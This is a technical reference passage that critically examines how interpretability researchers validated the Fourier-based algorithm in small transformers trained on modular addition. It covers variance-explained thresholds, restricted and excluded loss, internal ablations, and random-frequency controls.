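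Nanda and colleagues conclude that every network that had weight decay and generalised correctly implements "some variation" of the algorithm, including the network trained on 80% of the pairs, whose logit FVE is 63.9%. As worded, this conclusion does not cover the dropout networks, which had no weight decay. But they appear in the same table, under the heading that generalising models consistently use the algorithm.

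### Two kinds of bad fit

The logit FVE can be low because the list of frequencies is incomplete or because the formula has the wrong form at the listed frequencies. The projections help distinguish these cases because they involve only the listed frequencies.

In the 80% network, the projections fit well, with an average FVE of 94.1%, but the logit fit explains only 63.9% of the logits' variance. By the equation linking the two FVEs, the two listed frequencies, 38 and 41, carry only about 68% of that variance. This estimate is rough because the published average weights all projections equally.

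The network's test loss points the same way. At a distance of x = 3 from the correct answer, the cosines for frequencies 38 and 41 are still 0.998 and 0.849. Two equally weighted cosines would therefore each need a factor of about 100 to reach this network's loss of 5.8 · 10⁻⁷, compared with just under 7 for the five cosines of the mainline network. Weight decay makes such large factors implausible. The network probably uses at least one more frequency that the selection missed. (The estimates in this paragraph and the previous one were calculated for this reference.)

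The networks with dropout 0.2 have eight or nine listed frequencies, and their projections fit no better than their logits do. Adding frequencies to the list can't fix a poor match at those already on it. Their embedding matrices aren't sparse in the Fourier basis either. Nanda and colleagues suggest that these networks needed longer training and that dropout forces a network to keep redundant copies of its computation. They also point out that these networks are less accurate, at about 99.6%. All of this may be true and could explain the poor fit, but it isn't evidence that the networks use the formula.

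An average can also hide a bad fit at a single frequency. For the network trained on 40% of the pairs, the projections have a mean FVE of 83.3% and a standard deviation of 26.1 percentage points. Since no FVE can exceed 100%, at least one projection must be below 50%. The same is true of the network trained on 50%. The logit FVEs of the two networks are still 94.9% and 91.2%, respectively, presumably because the badly fitted projections account for little of the variance.

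### The missing threshold

Nanda and colleagues call the approximations good or the FVE values consistently close to 1. That describes the mainline network fairly, but they never state how low FVE would have to be to count against the algorithm.

Later papers have not settled on a standard. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a transformer to add modulo 59 when some of the numbers were replaced by variable names. To check for the known Fourier circuit, they compared the inputs to the neurons with a theoretical sum of two waves, one for each number. They illustrated a "near-perfect match" with one neuron and gave no numerical criterion. The neurons in a Pizza network also receive a sum of waves from the two numbers, so even a perfect match would not distinguish the Clock from the Pizza.

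Sager and colleagues checked the input frequencies, fitted the logits and compared results across seeds and training methods. They also report that the fitted function alone classifies every held-out pair correctly for two of their networks. This result is weak support, because a formula fitted to a network that has only memorised its training pairs can do the same.

A useful threshold would have to exceed the scores of plausible rival algorithms. Networks that square their inputs, like He and colleagues' idealised network, multiply each wave by a factor that depends on a − b, so the formula explains two-thirds of the variance regardless of the number of frequencies. A Pizza network would score about 81%. The mainline network scores 95%, well above both values. Of the 27 other networks, only ten reach 95%, and four score below 81% (the one trained on 80% of the pairs and the three with dropout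 0.2).

A threshold on the logit FVE also needs a rule for choosing the frequencies. Nanda and colleagues chose them separately for each network, and the number ranged from two to nine. Choosing frequencies this way can't produce a high FVE from random logits, but it weakens the claim that networks use only a few frequencies, because if more can be added until the fit looks good, no number of them would refute the claim.

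*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* derives that, when frequencies are chosen at random, a number proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to give the correct answer a good margin over the wrong ones. This predicts how the number of frequencies should grow, but not its exact value for a particular modulus. The networks of Nanda and colleagues used an average of 3.2 frequencies for P = 53 and 4.2 for P = 109, a difference in the expected direction. However, the networks with P = 53 generalised only after the weight decay was raised from 1 to 5, so the two groups differ in more than the modulus.

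A validator could remove most of this freedom by fixing a rule in advance, such as keeping the smallest set of frequencies that holds 99% of the squared weight in W_L. The mainline network would need at most five frequencies under this rule. The validator could also fit all 56 cosines to measure how much of the logits' variance depends on a+b−c alone, whatever the frequencies. If this fit raised the 80% network's FVE from 63.9% to around 94%, its list of frequencies was incomplete. If the FVE stayed near 64%, the formula itself was wrong for that network.

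## Keeping and removing frequencies in the output: restricted and excluded loss

Fitting the formula replaces the network's logits with five cosines. Nanda and colleagues also ran a milder test, which keeps the logits but removes selected frequencies from them. If the formula is right, removing the key frequencies should make the answers much worse, and removing everything else should not make them worse.

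### The operation

The test has four steps.

1. Run the network on all 113 × 113 pairs and record the 113 logits for each pair. Every candidate c now has a square table of 12,769 logits.
2. Take the two-dimensional Fourier transform of each table over a and b. The constant counts as a wave here, so some of the resulting 12,769 components depend on a alone or on b alone.
3. Set the weights of the unwanted components to zero in all 113 tables.
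4. Transform back to get a new set of logits, and calculate the loss from them.

Deleting one component leaves the weights of the others unchanged, but only because the transform covers the full table of input pairs. Each component's weight is therefore an average over the training and test pairs, so even a loss on the test pairs depends on the logits for the training pairs.

Nanda and colleagues define restricted loss as the loss after removing everything except the key-frequency components from the output. It is low if those components are enough to find the answer. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only those components, and it is high if the network depends on them.

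The excluded loss uses the training pairs because removing the key frequencies cannot reveal memorisation on unseen pairs. A network that has only memorised its training pairs has a high loss on unseen pairs with or without those frequencies. On the training pairs, its loss should stay low after they are removed, as Nanda also argues in a comment under *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*.

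Nanda and colleagues do not say which data set they use to compute the restricted loss. The percentages they report for finished networks use the test loss as the baseline.

The formula requires the weights to vary with c as cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c). The fit enforces this, but this filter doesn't, because it treats each candidate's table separately. The fit has five adjustable numbers, while the filtered logits keep at least ten for each of 113 candidates.

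### Which components belong to a frequency

Reproducing the test requires deciding which components count as "the key-frequency components". Each frequency k has eight candidates. Four depend on only one input: a cosine and a sine wave in a, and the same two waves in b. The other four are products of a wave in a and a wave in b.

As noted earlier, the four products can combine into waves in a − b as well as waves in a + b, so a filter that keeps all four products keeps both kinds. According to the formula, the waves in a − b should be absent, so this filter is looser than one that keeps only cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)).

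Nanda and colleagues count the components in two ways. They describe ablating the finished network by deleting all but 40 components, which fits eight components for each of five frequencies. They define the restricted loss by keeping a constant and 20 terms "corresponding to" cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)), which fits four products for each frequency. Both counts are larger than in the strict version, which keeps only ten waves, the cosine and sine of w_k(a+b) for each frequency.

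The strict version appears in *Grokking Modular Addition* (Balcells, 2024), a worked reproduction with code that loads a saved copy of the mainline network. The table compares the versions.

| What remains for each key frequency | Total for five frequencies | Loss on the mainline network |
|---|---|---|
| Waves in a alone, waves in b alone and four products | 40 components | 7.24 · 10⁻⁸ (probable reading of Nanda and colleagues) |
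| Four products | 20 components and a constant | No separate figure for the finished network |
| cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)) | 10 waves | 1.05 · 10⁻⁹ (Balcells, all pairs) |
| One weight, as in the fitted formula | 5 weights | 4.7 · 10⁻⁸ |

Keeping or removing the waves that depend on a alone or b alone should make little difference in this network. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* reports that the neurons contain these waves, but that they cancel in the logits, leaving only the products of a wave in a and a wave in b.

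In other networks, choosing between the eight-component version and the four products can change the result. The idealised network of He and colleagues uses every frequency and has false peaks at c = 2a and c = 2b. These peaks consist of waves in a alone or in b alone, because cos(w_k(2a − c)) is a wave in a with twice the frequency. The four products would therefore exclude the false peaks that the eight-component version would keep.

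The figure from Balcells is hard to reconcile with the others. The neuron projections showed that the part of the logits that depends on a + b nearly matches the fitted formula, so the two should have similar losses. But their losses differ by a factor of about 45, and weights would have to be about 20% larger to produce that gap (calculated for this reference). The choice of pairs can't be the reason, because a formula in a + b − c has the same loss on every pair. Balcells also applies a bias correction based on the original logits, but it is unclear whether this explains the gap. Until someone resolves it, anyone reproducing the result should not expect to match either number closely, and should publish the exact list of components with the result.

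The experimenter also has to choose the frequencies. Nanda and colleagues mention a variant that avoids this choice by computing the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value. They report that the resulting plots look broadly similar.

### Removing one frequency at a time

Nanda and colleagues first removed frequencies one at a time from the logits of the mainline network. The loss rose considerably when they removed any of the five key frequencies, but did not rise when they removed any of the other 51. They plot these results without giving the values.

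Balcells reports numbers for a closely related test, which subtracts the contribution of one frequency's neurons from the logits. This is close to removing that frequency from the output, because most neurons respond mainly to one key frequency and all neurons' contributions to the logits add up.

The formula predicts how much each removal raises the loss. The table compares the measured losses with those the formula gives when one cosine is dropped, using the weights derived earlier from the projections. The predictions were calculated for this reference.

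| Frequency removed | Its weight α_k | Loss according to the formula | Loss measured by Balcells |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.00000009 | 0.00000020 |
| 14 | 5.9 | 0.00008 | 0.00020 |
| 35 | 5.6 | 0.00027 | 0.00046 |
| 41 | 5.9 | 0.0011 | 0.0019 |
| 42 | 8.9 | 0.0028 | 0.0052 |
| 52 | 8.5 | 0.019 | 0.024 |

The measured losses span two orders of magnitude across the five frequencies, and the formula predicts their order correctly and each value to within a factor of about 2.5. Frequency 42 has the largest weight, but removing frequency 52 does almost five times as much damage because frequency 52 suppresses the strongest wrong answer, the one at a distance of 16.

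This agreement is stronger evidence than simply finding that key frequencies matter, because nobody adjusted the weights to match these losses. Removing any one frequency from the dense table, key or not, would raise its loss by about 47% (calculated for this reference), whereas removing a key frequency in the mainline network raises the loss by a factor of between about a thousand and more than a hundred thousand.

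Nanda and colleagues conclude that the five frequencies are "necessary" components. The network does need all five for its low loss, but probably not to answer correctly. Without frequency 52, the formula still scores the correct answer at least 4.6 above every wrong one. Balcells likewise notes that the network can lose any single frequency without catastrophic damage.

### Keeping or removing all the key frequencies

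Next, Nanda and colleagues deleted everything except the key frequencies. The mainline network's loss fell by 70%, from 2.41 · 10⁻⁷ to 7.24 · 10⁻⁸. When they removed the key frequencies instead, its performance fell to chance. They repeated both operations on the four networks that differ only in their random starting point.

| Seed | Key frequencies | Original test loss | Loss with key frequencies removed | Loss with only key frequencies kept |
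|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.07 · 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 5.7 · 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 3 | 2.10 · 10⁻⁷ | 11 | 6.2 · 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 4 | 2.05 · 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | 5.5 · 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 4 | 2.33 · 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 | 6.0 · 10⁻⁸ |

After removal, all four losses are above the chance level of 4.73, the loss that a network following the formula exactly would have. The trained networks' outputs also contain leftovers that the formula doesn't describe. If these leftovers don't favor the correct answer on average, they can only raise the loss above 4.73, and the more they vary, the more they raise it.

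The leftovers don't have to be large to do this. If they were random and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the loss would be about 4.73 + σ²/2, so losses of 6.5 to 6.8 correspond to a σ of about 2. The cosines in those three networks have a combined standard deviation of 17 or 18. In the network with seed 2, which has only three key frequencies and needs larger weights, the combined standard deviation is about 36. Leftovers of the same relative size would be twice as large there, which probably explains its loss of 11. (These estimates were calculated for this reference from the published coefficients.)

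A few very confident mistakes can raise the average loss above chance, so the loss alone does not show how many answers are still right. Nanda and colleagues do not list accuracies after the removal for these four networks, and a reproduction should add them.

The results rule out the dense table. As calculated earlier, such a table depends little on any five frequencies and does badly with only those five. The trained networks show the opposite in both columns.

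The memorising network, which stores only its training pairs, also fails, provided that the validator looks at the loss. If its stored answers have a logit of 20, keeping five frequencies gives the right answer on all pairs, as the five-cosine fit did, but the restricted loss would be about 4.2, barely better than guessing. The stored logits would have to be around 1,300 to bring the restricted loss down to the mainline network's level (both figures were calculated for this reference). Logits that large would make the training loss far lower than any that Nanda and colleagues observed, so a restricted loss is easiest to interpret beside the loss of the intact network.

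A Pizza network, however, would pass both tests. In an idealised version, the logits are

|cos(w_k(a−b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a+b−c)), summed over the key frequencies.

The factor in front of the Pizza's cosine varies with a − b, but its Fourier series starts with the constant 2/π ≈ 0.64. The later terms, multiplied by the cosine, produce components that do not belong to frequency k, such as waves in a alone at twice the frequency. Keeping only the products at the key frequencies therefore leaves 0.64 · cos(w_k(a+b−c)), which is the Clock's formula with a smaller weight and without the dependence on a − b that distinguishes the Pizza. Removing those products instead leaves logits in which the correct answer has no average advantage, so the loss ends above chance, as it does for the trained networks. This analysis was done for this reference.

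### How much a lower loss proves

Nanda and colleagues stress that performance improves when they delete the other components. The average chance of a wrong answer fell from about 2.4 to 0.7 in ten million, which is a large improvement as a percentage but a small one in absolute terms. Accuracy was 100% before and after.

At this level, small changes in the size of the logits have large effects on the loss. Nanda and colleagues point out that a network with perfect accuracy can lower its loss most easily by scaling up its logits. According to a calculation for this reference, multiplying all of the mainline network's logits by about 1.07 would have roughly the same effect as the filter, but would provide no evidence about frequencies.

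When they removed the skip connection around the neurons, loss also rose almost fourfold, and they treated that rise as unimportant. By that standard, a threefold fall in loss is too small to count in favour of a simplification.

We should also expect some improvement from any network. Suppose a filter keeps the waves in a + b at all 56 frequencies and deletes the rest. This replaces each logit with its average over the 113 pairs that have the same sum. As with the fitted formula, this averaging cannot raise the mean loss over all pairs, whether the network multiplies sines and cosines or looks up stored rows. Only deleting some of the 56 frequencies can raise the loss, and the restricted loss exceeds the original loss only if that increase is larger than the reduction from averaging.

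The main evidence is therefore that the loss did not rise sharply. The test could have failed clearly, since the loss would have increased by a factor of more than ten million for the dense table. The improvement was similar in all five networks, between 70% and 74%, which adds a little to the evidence. It suggests that the deleted components are mostly noise and not a weak second mechanism that helps the network.

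Balcells applied a similar filter to the neurons, and the loss fell only from 2.02 · 10⁻⁷ to 1.87 · 10⁻⁷. He draws a more cautious conclusion, writing that the result does not immediately prove the hypothesis but "fails to disprove it".

### A network that fails the test: modular subtraction

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* that a network can solve its task and still have a high restricted loss. This matters because the test would be of little use if every accurate network passed it.

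They trained one-layer transformers with P = 97 on several operations, including subtraction (a − b), using 30% of all pairs and the same optimiser and weight decay as Nanda and colleagues. In theory, the formula extends easily to subtraction, because cos(w_k(a−b−c)) peaks at the correct answer and needs only a change of sign in the trigonometric identities. The embeddings for addition and subtraction also looked similar, each with a few dominant frequencies.

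Unlike addition, subtraction requires the network to distinguish its inputs, because swapping a and b reverses the sign of the result. The same embedding matrix serves both numbers, so the network can't relabel b as −b. Furuta and colleagues found an asymmetric neuron-logit map for subtraction, with more weight on cosines than on sines.

To find out which parts of the logits matter, this analysis splits them into three: the key frequencies, the other frequencies, and the residuals, which are what remains after subtracting the contributions of all frequencies. The residuals are presumably mainly products of terms with two different frequencies, such as cos(w_14 a) cos(w_28 b). The table gives the loss for every combination of these parts. A uniform guess would have a loss of ln 97 ≈ 4.57.

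| Parts of the logits kept | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.01 · 10⁻⁷ | 1.34 · 10⁻⁷ |
| Key frequencies (restricted loss) | 4.99 · 10⁻⁸ | 0.714 |
| Key and other frequencies | 4.99 · 10⁻⁸ | 0.558 |
| Key frequencies and residuals | 1.02 · 10⁻⁷ | 5.35 · 10⁻⁶ |
| Other frequencies | 4.58 | 7.74 |
| Residuals | 5.39 | 21.8 |
| Other frequencies and residuals | 5.38 | 21.9 |

For addition, the table confirms the result of Nanda and colleagues with a different modulus. Keeping only the key frequencies halves the loss. Restoring the other frequencies changes almost nothing, and keeping only those does no better than guessing. Restoring the residuals returns the loss to its original level, so the noise is in the residuals.

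For subtraction, the restricted loss is about five million times the original loss but still well below chance level, so the key frequencies account for much of the network's performance but aren't sufficient. Furuta and colleagues also identify several "dependent" frequencies, non-key frequencies whose removal increases the restricted loss, and emphasise that the network depends on them subtly.

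Judging by their own table, the residuals seem to matter more than the other frequencies. Restoring the other frequencies lowers the loss only from 0.714 to 0.558, while restoring the residuals lowers it to 5.35 · 10⁻⁶. Once the residuals are restored, the other frequencies become important, and restoring them too reduces the remaining loss by a factor of 40. A longer list of key frequencies would therefore not make the simple formula accurate for subtraction, because no list of single frequencies includes the residuals.

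It is still unknown what the subtraction networks compute instead, and Furuta and colleagues do not derive an exact algorithm for them. They report averaging their experiments over three random seeds but give no spread for these losses, so a single bad network could account for much of a mean such as 0.714. The values in the table would also change if a better-chosen filter moved some waves from the residuals to the key frequencies.

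The subtraction result also shows why removing the key frequencies is a weak test on its own. Without them, the loss is 21.9 for subtraction, far higher than the 5.38 for addition. Someone who ran only this test might have concluded that the formula was even better supported for subtraction. But the test shows only that a network needs its key frequencies, and the restricted loss is needed to show whether it can do without the rest.

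Removing the unimportant frequencies one at a time has a similar limitation, because it never removes the components that mix two frequencies, which mattered most for subtraction. With P = 113, if each of the 56 frequencies has eight components, they have 448 in total, and the other 12,320 components apart from the constant are mixed. Computing the restricted loss means deleting all the mixed components at once, which did not harm the five addition networks of Nanda and colleagues.

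## Replacing parts inside the network

Keeping or removing frequencies in the output changes the logits only after the network has computed them. Nanda and colleagues also replaced parts inside the mainline network (its attention patterns, its neurons and the directions that W_L reads) with approximations taken from the algorithm, and measured the loss each time. These checks could in principle support claims 3 and 4, that the neurons carry the cosine and sine of w_k(a+b) and that the network computes them by multiplication. Whether they do depends largely on whether the replacement comes before or after the ReLU.

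### Attention

At the position of "=", each head divides its attention between a and b. It gives only 0.1% to 0.4% to "=" itself, and removing this share doesn't affect performance. The share given to a is then

σ(C[a] − C[b]),

where C is a list of 113 numbers that follows from the head's weights, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Nanda and colleagues found that a single wave explains between 92% and 99% of the variance in each head's list. The inputs to the sigmoid run from about −5 to 5, and a straight line explains 97.5% of the variance over that range. Each head's share is therefore roughly

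0.5 + α(cos(w_k a) − cos(w_k b)) + β(sin(w_k a) − sin(w_k b)).

| Head | Frequency k of the pattern | FVE | Frequencies in the content the head moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 99.03% | Almost only 35 |
| 1 | 42 | 98.49% | All five |
| 2 | 52 | 99.07% | Almost only 52 |
| 3 | 42 | 97.91% | All five |

To test the approximation, the researchers replaced the sigmoid with the best-fitting straight line and ran the rest of the network unchanged. The loss fell from 2.41 · 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 · 10⁻⁷, so the network evidently works without the bends at the ends of the sigmoid. The fitted pattern for head 0 ranges from about −0.09 to 1.09 (calculated for this reference), which means that for some pairs it gives one number a negative share of attention, something a real attention head can't do.

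The straight line matters because it turns a head into a multiplier. Write g(a) for the wave in the pattern and V(a) for the content that the head moves from the position of a. Since the shares of a and b add up to 1, the head's output is

½(V(a) + V(b)) + (g(a) − g(b)) · (V(a) − V(b)).

The second term contains products of a wave in a and a wave in b. How close these come to the addition formulas is a matter of algebra, worked out here for this reference. Let u and v be the angles of a and b, measured so that g is a cosine. The part of V that varies as a sine gives

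(cos u − cos v)(sin u − sin v) = ½ sin 2u + ½ sin 2v − sin(u+v),

which contains the required sine and no wave in u − v. The part that varies as a cosine gives

(cos u − cos v)² = 1 + ½ cos 2u + ½ cos 2v − cos(u+v) − cos(u−v),

in which an unwanted wave in u − v is as large as the required one. One head can therefore supply the sine of the sum, but later parts of the network have to separate the cosine of the sum from the cosine of the difference.

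Only heads 0 and 2 multiply this way. Heads 1 and 3 have nearly opposite attention patterns and move nearly the same content, so their products cancel, leaving a combined output of V(a) + V(b). Nanda and colleagues conclude that these two heads amplify the embedding, and speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding small.

Attention therefore multiplies waves at frequencies 35 and 52, while the ReLU neurons must do all the multiplying for 14, 41 and 42. The neuron projections do not show this difference. Frequency 41, which has no multiplying head, has an FVE of 97.0%, and frequency 35, which has one, has FVEs of 96.8% and 96.5%. Someone who checked only the end of the computation would have no reason to suspect that the network multiplies in two different ways.

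The sigmoid test rules out the possibility that the heads act as switches that pick one of the two numbers. It doesn't show that the network depends on the heads' products, because a head that always mixed a and b equally would also pass, with a flat line. A sharper test would fix the attention of heads 0 and 2 at one half on each number. If their products matter, frequencies 35 and 52 should weaken in the logits, while 14, 41 and 42 should stay about the same.

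### Removing the heads

Nanda and colleagues also set the output of all heads to zero, which raised the loss to 24.3. This does not help confirm the Fourier algorithm, because any network of this design would fail the test, including one that had memorised a table. The heads are the only route from a and b to the position of "=", so without them the network produces the same 113 logits for every pair. Each answer is correct equally often, so no fixed set of logits can have an average loss below 4.73 over all pairs.

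Removing the skip connection around the heads is more informative. It raised the loss to 19.1, although this connection carries no information about a or b. All it carries is the vector for "=", which is identical for every pair, and which shifts the input of each neuron by a fixed amount. Replacing the connection with its average would change nothing at all. Removing it moves the point at which each ReLU switches on, and that is enough to ruin the answers. The formula has no term for these fixed shifts, so an explanation that stops at the formula leaves out something the network can't do without. (These two readings of the ablations are this reference's.)

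### Neurons

Nanda and colleagues next approximated each of the 512 neurons by a polynomial of degree 2 in the sines and cosines of one key frequency. Such a polynomial combines a constant, a cosine and a sine wave in a, the same two waves in b, and products of two of these waves. For 433 neurons (84.6%), the approximation explained more than 85% of the neuron's variance. They grouped these neurons by frequency and found that each group writes to the logits almost entirely at its own frequency. The group for k = 14, for example, has 44 neurons, and the corresponding columns of W_L contain little besides cos(w_14 c) and sin(w_14 c).

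The fits rule out some alternative explanations, such as a lookup network with 12,769 neurons, one for each pair. Each neuron would be active only on its own pair, and its column in W_L would hold the formula's scores for that pair. This network's logits would match the formula exactly, but a polynomial with a constant, four waves and four products would explain only 0.06% of each neuron's variance (calculated for this reference).

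These replacement tests are much less useful for ruling out rival algorithms that start from the same circles. If a neuron receives cos u + cos v, where u and v are the angles of a and b, the same nine-term polynomial explains about 96% of the variance of its output, whatever the network later does with that output. A good fit therefore shows mainly that the neuron's input is made of waves at a single frequency. Neurons in a Pizza network also receive such sums, so they would pass the test.

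Nanda and colleagues first replaced the 433 neurons with the polynomials and left the other 79 unchanged. The loss rose by 3%, from 2.41 · 10⁻⁷ to 2.48 · 10⁻⁷, and accuracy did not change. In a second replacement, they kept only the parts of each polynomial that correspond to cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)). The loss fell by 77%, to 5.54 · 10⁻⁸. They take this as validation that trigonometric identities in the neurons produce the logits.

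The second replacement removes much more of the neurons' output than its effect on the loss suggests. In the idealised neuron that receives cos u + cos v, the wave in a + b accounts for only about 11% of the output variance. The waves in a alone and b alone account for about three-quarters, and the wave in a − b accounts for another 11%. What comes after the neurons explains why the network still answers correctly after losing nearly nine-tenths of this variance.

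### The read-out

In the last replacement, Nanda and colleagues projected the neuron activations onto the ten directions u_k and v_k that make up most of W_L, reducing the 512 activations to ten numbers. The loss fell by about 50%, to 1.19 · 10⁻⁷. When they instead kept only the part of the activations perpendicular to all ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, above the chance level of 4.73. They conclude that the network achieves its low loss using only these ten directions.

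### What linearity guarantees

The two arguments below, worked out for this reference, show that the earlier results on the output filter and the structure of W_L nearly determined the outcomes of most replacements after the ReLU.

**Filtering the neurons.** Write N_n(a,b) for the activation of neuron n. Apart from the skip connection, the logit for candidate c is a fixed weighted sum of activations:

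logit(a,b,c) = Σ W_L[c,n] · N_n(a,b), summed over the neurons.

Let F be a filter that keeps chosen waves in a table over a and b and deletes the rest. Filtering a weighted sum gives the same result as filtering each item first and then adding:

F(Σ W_L[c,n] · N_n) = Σ W_L[c,n] · F(N_n).

The left side is the output filter from the previous section, and the right side is the neuron filter. They give identical logits, except for the contributions of the skip connection and of any neurons that are not filtered. The neuron filter can remove the waves in a − b and in single inputs because W_L would cancel them anyway.

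The lookup network shows that the neuron filter can rule out little. Filtering spreads each neuron's response over many pairs, so no neuron stores a single pair any more. But the responses still sum to the same logits, and the loss doesn't change.

The loss falls for the same reason as it does with the output filter. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), which studies how the hidden layer of networks for modular addition develops, describes projecting onto functions of a + b as averaging each hidden feature over all pairs with the same sum. It then measures the share of the features' variation that survives. Because the logits depend linearly on the neurons, averaging the neurons also averages the logits, so the mean loss can't rise. A good result doesn't require a large share of the variation to survive, since the share is only about 11% for the idealised neuron.

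Linearity also helps find discrepancies. In Balcells's reproduction, the loss after filtering the neurons was nearly 180 times the loss after filtering the output. The two filters must have kept different components, unless the skip connection or his bias correction explains the gap.

Nanda and colleagues' results are similarly puzzling. The output filter lowered the loss by 70%, but the polynomials raised it by 3%. One would expect similar losses, because the polynomials keep roughly the same components in each group of neurons as the output filter does, and W_L writes each group to one frequency. The filter's improvement probably comes mostly from deleting something that the polynomials leave in place. The candidates are the 79 other neurons, the skip connection, and squares such as cos²(w_k a), which belong to frequency 2k and which a polynomial of degree 2 may include. This is harder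 to check because the code for the plot of the neuron fits is missing, according to *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*.

**Projecting onto the ten directions.** Suppose W_L consisted of the ten directions and nothing else. Any list of activations N splits into a part P that lies along the ten directions and a part Q perpendicular to them. Each row of W_L is a combination of the ten directions, so multiplying it by Q gives zero, and

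W_L · N = W_L · P + W_L · Q = W_L · P.

Keeping only P would leave the logits exactly as they were, and keeping only Q would make them all zero, giving a loss of 4.73. Both results would hold even if the activations were random numbers, so the projection provides no evidence about what the neurons compute. It tests whether W_L has ten important directions, which the small residual of 0.55% had already shown.

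The measured losses differ slightly from these predictions because the residual isn't zero and the skip connection also contributes. If the remainder is again treated as normally distributed noise, the loss of 5.27 implies a standard deviation σ of 1.04 in every logit. Removing such noise from the intact network would divide its loss by about exp(σ²), so the halving of the loss implies a σ of 0.84. Noise of roughly this size would explain both results, and it is small compared with the cosines in the logits, which have a combined standard deviation of about 11.

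### The skip connection and an uneven standard

Both arguments leave out the skip connection around the neurons, as Nanda and colleagues did throughout their analysis. Setting the connection to zero raised the loss almost fourfold, and setting it to its average tripled the loss, but they judged both increases negligible. Yet when other changes lower the same tiny loss by 50% or 77%, they treat the decrease as evidence for the algorithm.

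A fairer comparison uses the logarithm of the ratio of new loss to old, which treats increases and decreases alike. When a network is almost always right, its loss shrinks by a factor of e each time the correct answer's logit rises by 1 relative to all the others, so the logarithm gives the size of the change in the correct answer's effective lead (calculated for this reference).

| Change to the mainline network | Loss | Change in the effective lead |
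|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 · 10⁻⁷ | – |
| Sigmoid replaced by a straight line | 2.12 · 10⁻⁷ | +0.13 |
| 433 neurons replaced by polynomials | 2.48 · 10⁻⁷ | −0.03 |
| Only waves in a + b kept in the neurons | 5.54 · 10⁻⁸ | +1.47 |
| Activations projected onto ten directions | 1.19 · 10⁻⁷ | +0.71 |
| Skip connection around the neurons averaged | 7.25 · 10⁻⁷ | −1.10 |
| Skip connection around the neurons set to zero | 9.12 · 10⁻⁷ | −1.33 |

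Removing the skip connection worsens performance by almost as much as the strict neuron filter improves it. The correct answer needs an effective lead of at least 15 to reach the original loss, and every change in the table is less than a tenth of that lead. If the last two rows are unimportant, so are the gains. None of these changes does serious damage, which supports leaving the removed parts out of a description of the network, and the improvements add very little to that support.

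In the two skip-connection results, averaging accounts for most of the drop in performance, even though it removes only what varies from pair to pair. The connection therefore carries some information about a and b that helps the network answer. One possible source is heads 0 and 2, whose products already include waves in a + b at frequencies 35 and 52, which the skip connection passes directly to the logits. A validator could test this by fitting the formula to the skip connection's share of the logits.

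Nanda and colleagues also averaged the skip connection in their other networks. The mean loss rose from 1.94 · 10⁻⁷ to 6.53 · 10⁻⁷ for P = 109 and from 1.83 · 10⁻⁷ to 7.74 · 10⁻⁷ for the networks trained on different shares of the pairs, with accuracy still at 100% in both cases. In the networks with dropout, the loss fell slightly. In the two-layer networks, accuracy dropped from 99.6% to 98.7%. They report no significant penalty in any of these networks, but the rate of wrong answers in the two-layer ones roughly tripled. The assumption that everything passes through the neurons is therefore weaker for the two-layer networks, and so is the analysis of W_L, which depends on it.

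### Filtering the input frequencies, with a random control

The linearity argument does not apply to changes made before the ReLU. Removing a wave from the embedding changes each neuron's input, so its ReLU may switch on for different pairs. In general, no filter applied to the original logits reproduces the result.

Sager and colleagues made a change of this kind in their networks for addition modulo 31, which have no attention and two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons. For each network, they ranked the 15 possible frequencies by total power in the first layer's weights, so the ranking didn't depend on how the network performed on any data. They then either kept only the top k frequencies in the weights for both inputs or removed them, always keeping the constant, and measured accuracy on unseen pairs.

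Their control repeats the operation with k random frequencies and averages the results over 20 draws per network. The table gives mean accuracies over five seeds for normally trained networks.

| Frequencies kept or removed | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top frequencies kept | 23% | 57% | 86% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Random frequencies kept | 10% | 21% | 40% | 58% | 76% | 90% |
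| Top frequencies removed | 83% | 44% | 19% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Random frequencies removed | 94% | 83% | 62% | 44% | 27% | 13% |

Removing the top six frequencies cuts accuracy to 19%, while removing six at random, as a control, cuts it to 62% because the network loses part of its input. Only the difference between the two figures is evidence about the ranking. Similarly, keeping only the top ten frequencies preserves perfect accuracy, but keeping ten random ones still gives 76%.

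The control also tests whether a network uses every frequency equally, as the dense table does in its output. If it did, keeping or removing the top frequencies would have the same effect as keeping or removing random ones. Sager and colleagues found that the top frequencies mattered more in both cases, for every k from 2 to 14 and in every seed. The same was true, with smaller differences, of the networks in which they had equalised the training signal across neurons. In those networks, keeping the top six frequencies gave 69%, compared with 43% for a random six.

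If anything, the random draws understate the contrast, since they include some of the top frequencies. Six random frequencies out of 15 contain 2.4 of the top six on average, and twelve contain at least nine of the top twelve. In the table, the nine weakest frequencies, which include none of the top six, give 19%, while the eight strongest alone give 97%.

With a constructed network, an experimenter can test more than 20 draws. In their frequency ablation, He and colleagues averaged the loss of such a network over all possible combinations of a given number of frequencies. The mainline network has millions of possible sets of five frequencies, so random draws are the practical choice there, but they would also be a weaker test. The embedding contains only six frequencies of appreciable size, and more than half of all random sets of five would include none of them (calculated for this reference).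 Beating such a control would show little beyond the sparsity already visible in W_E.

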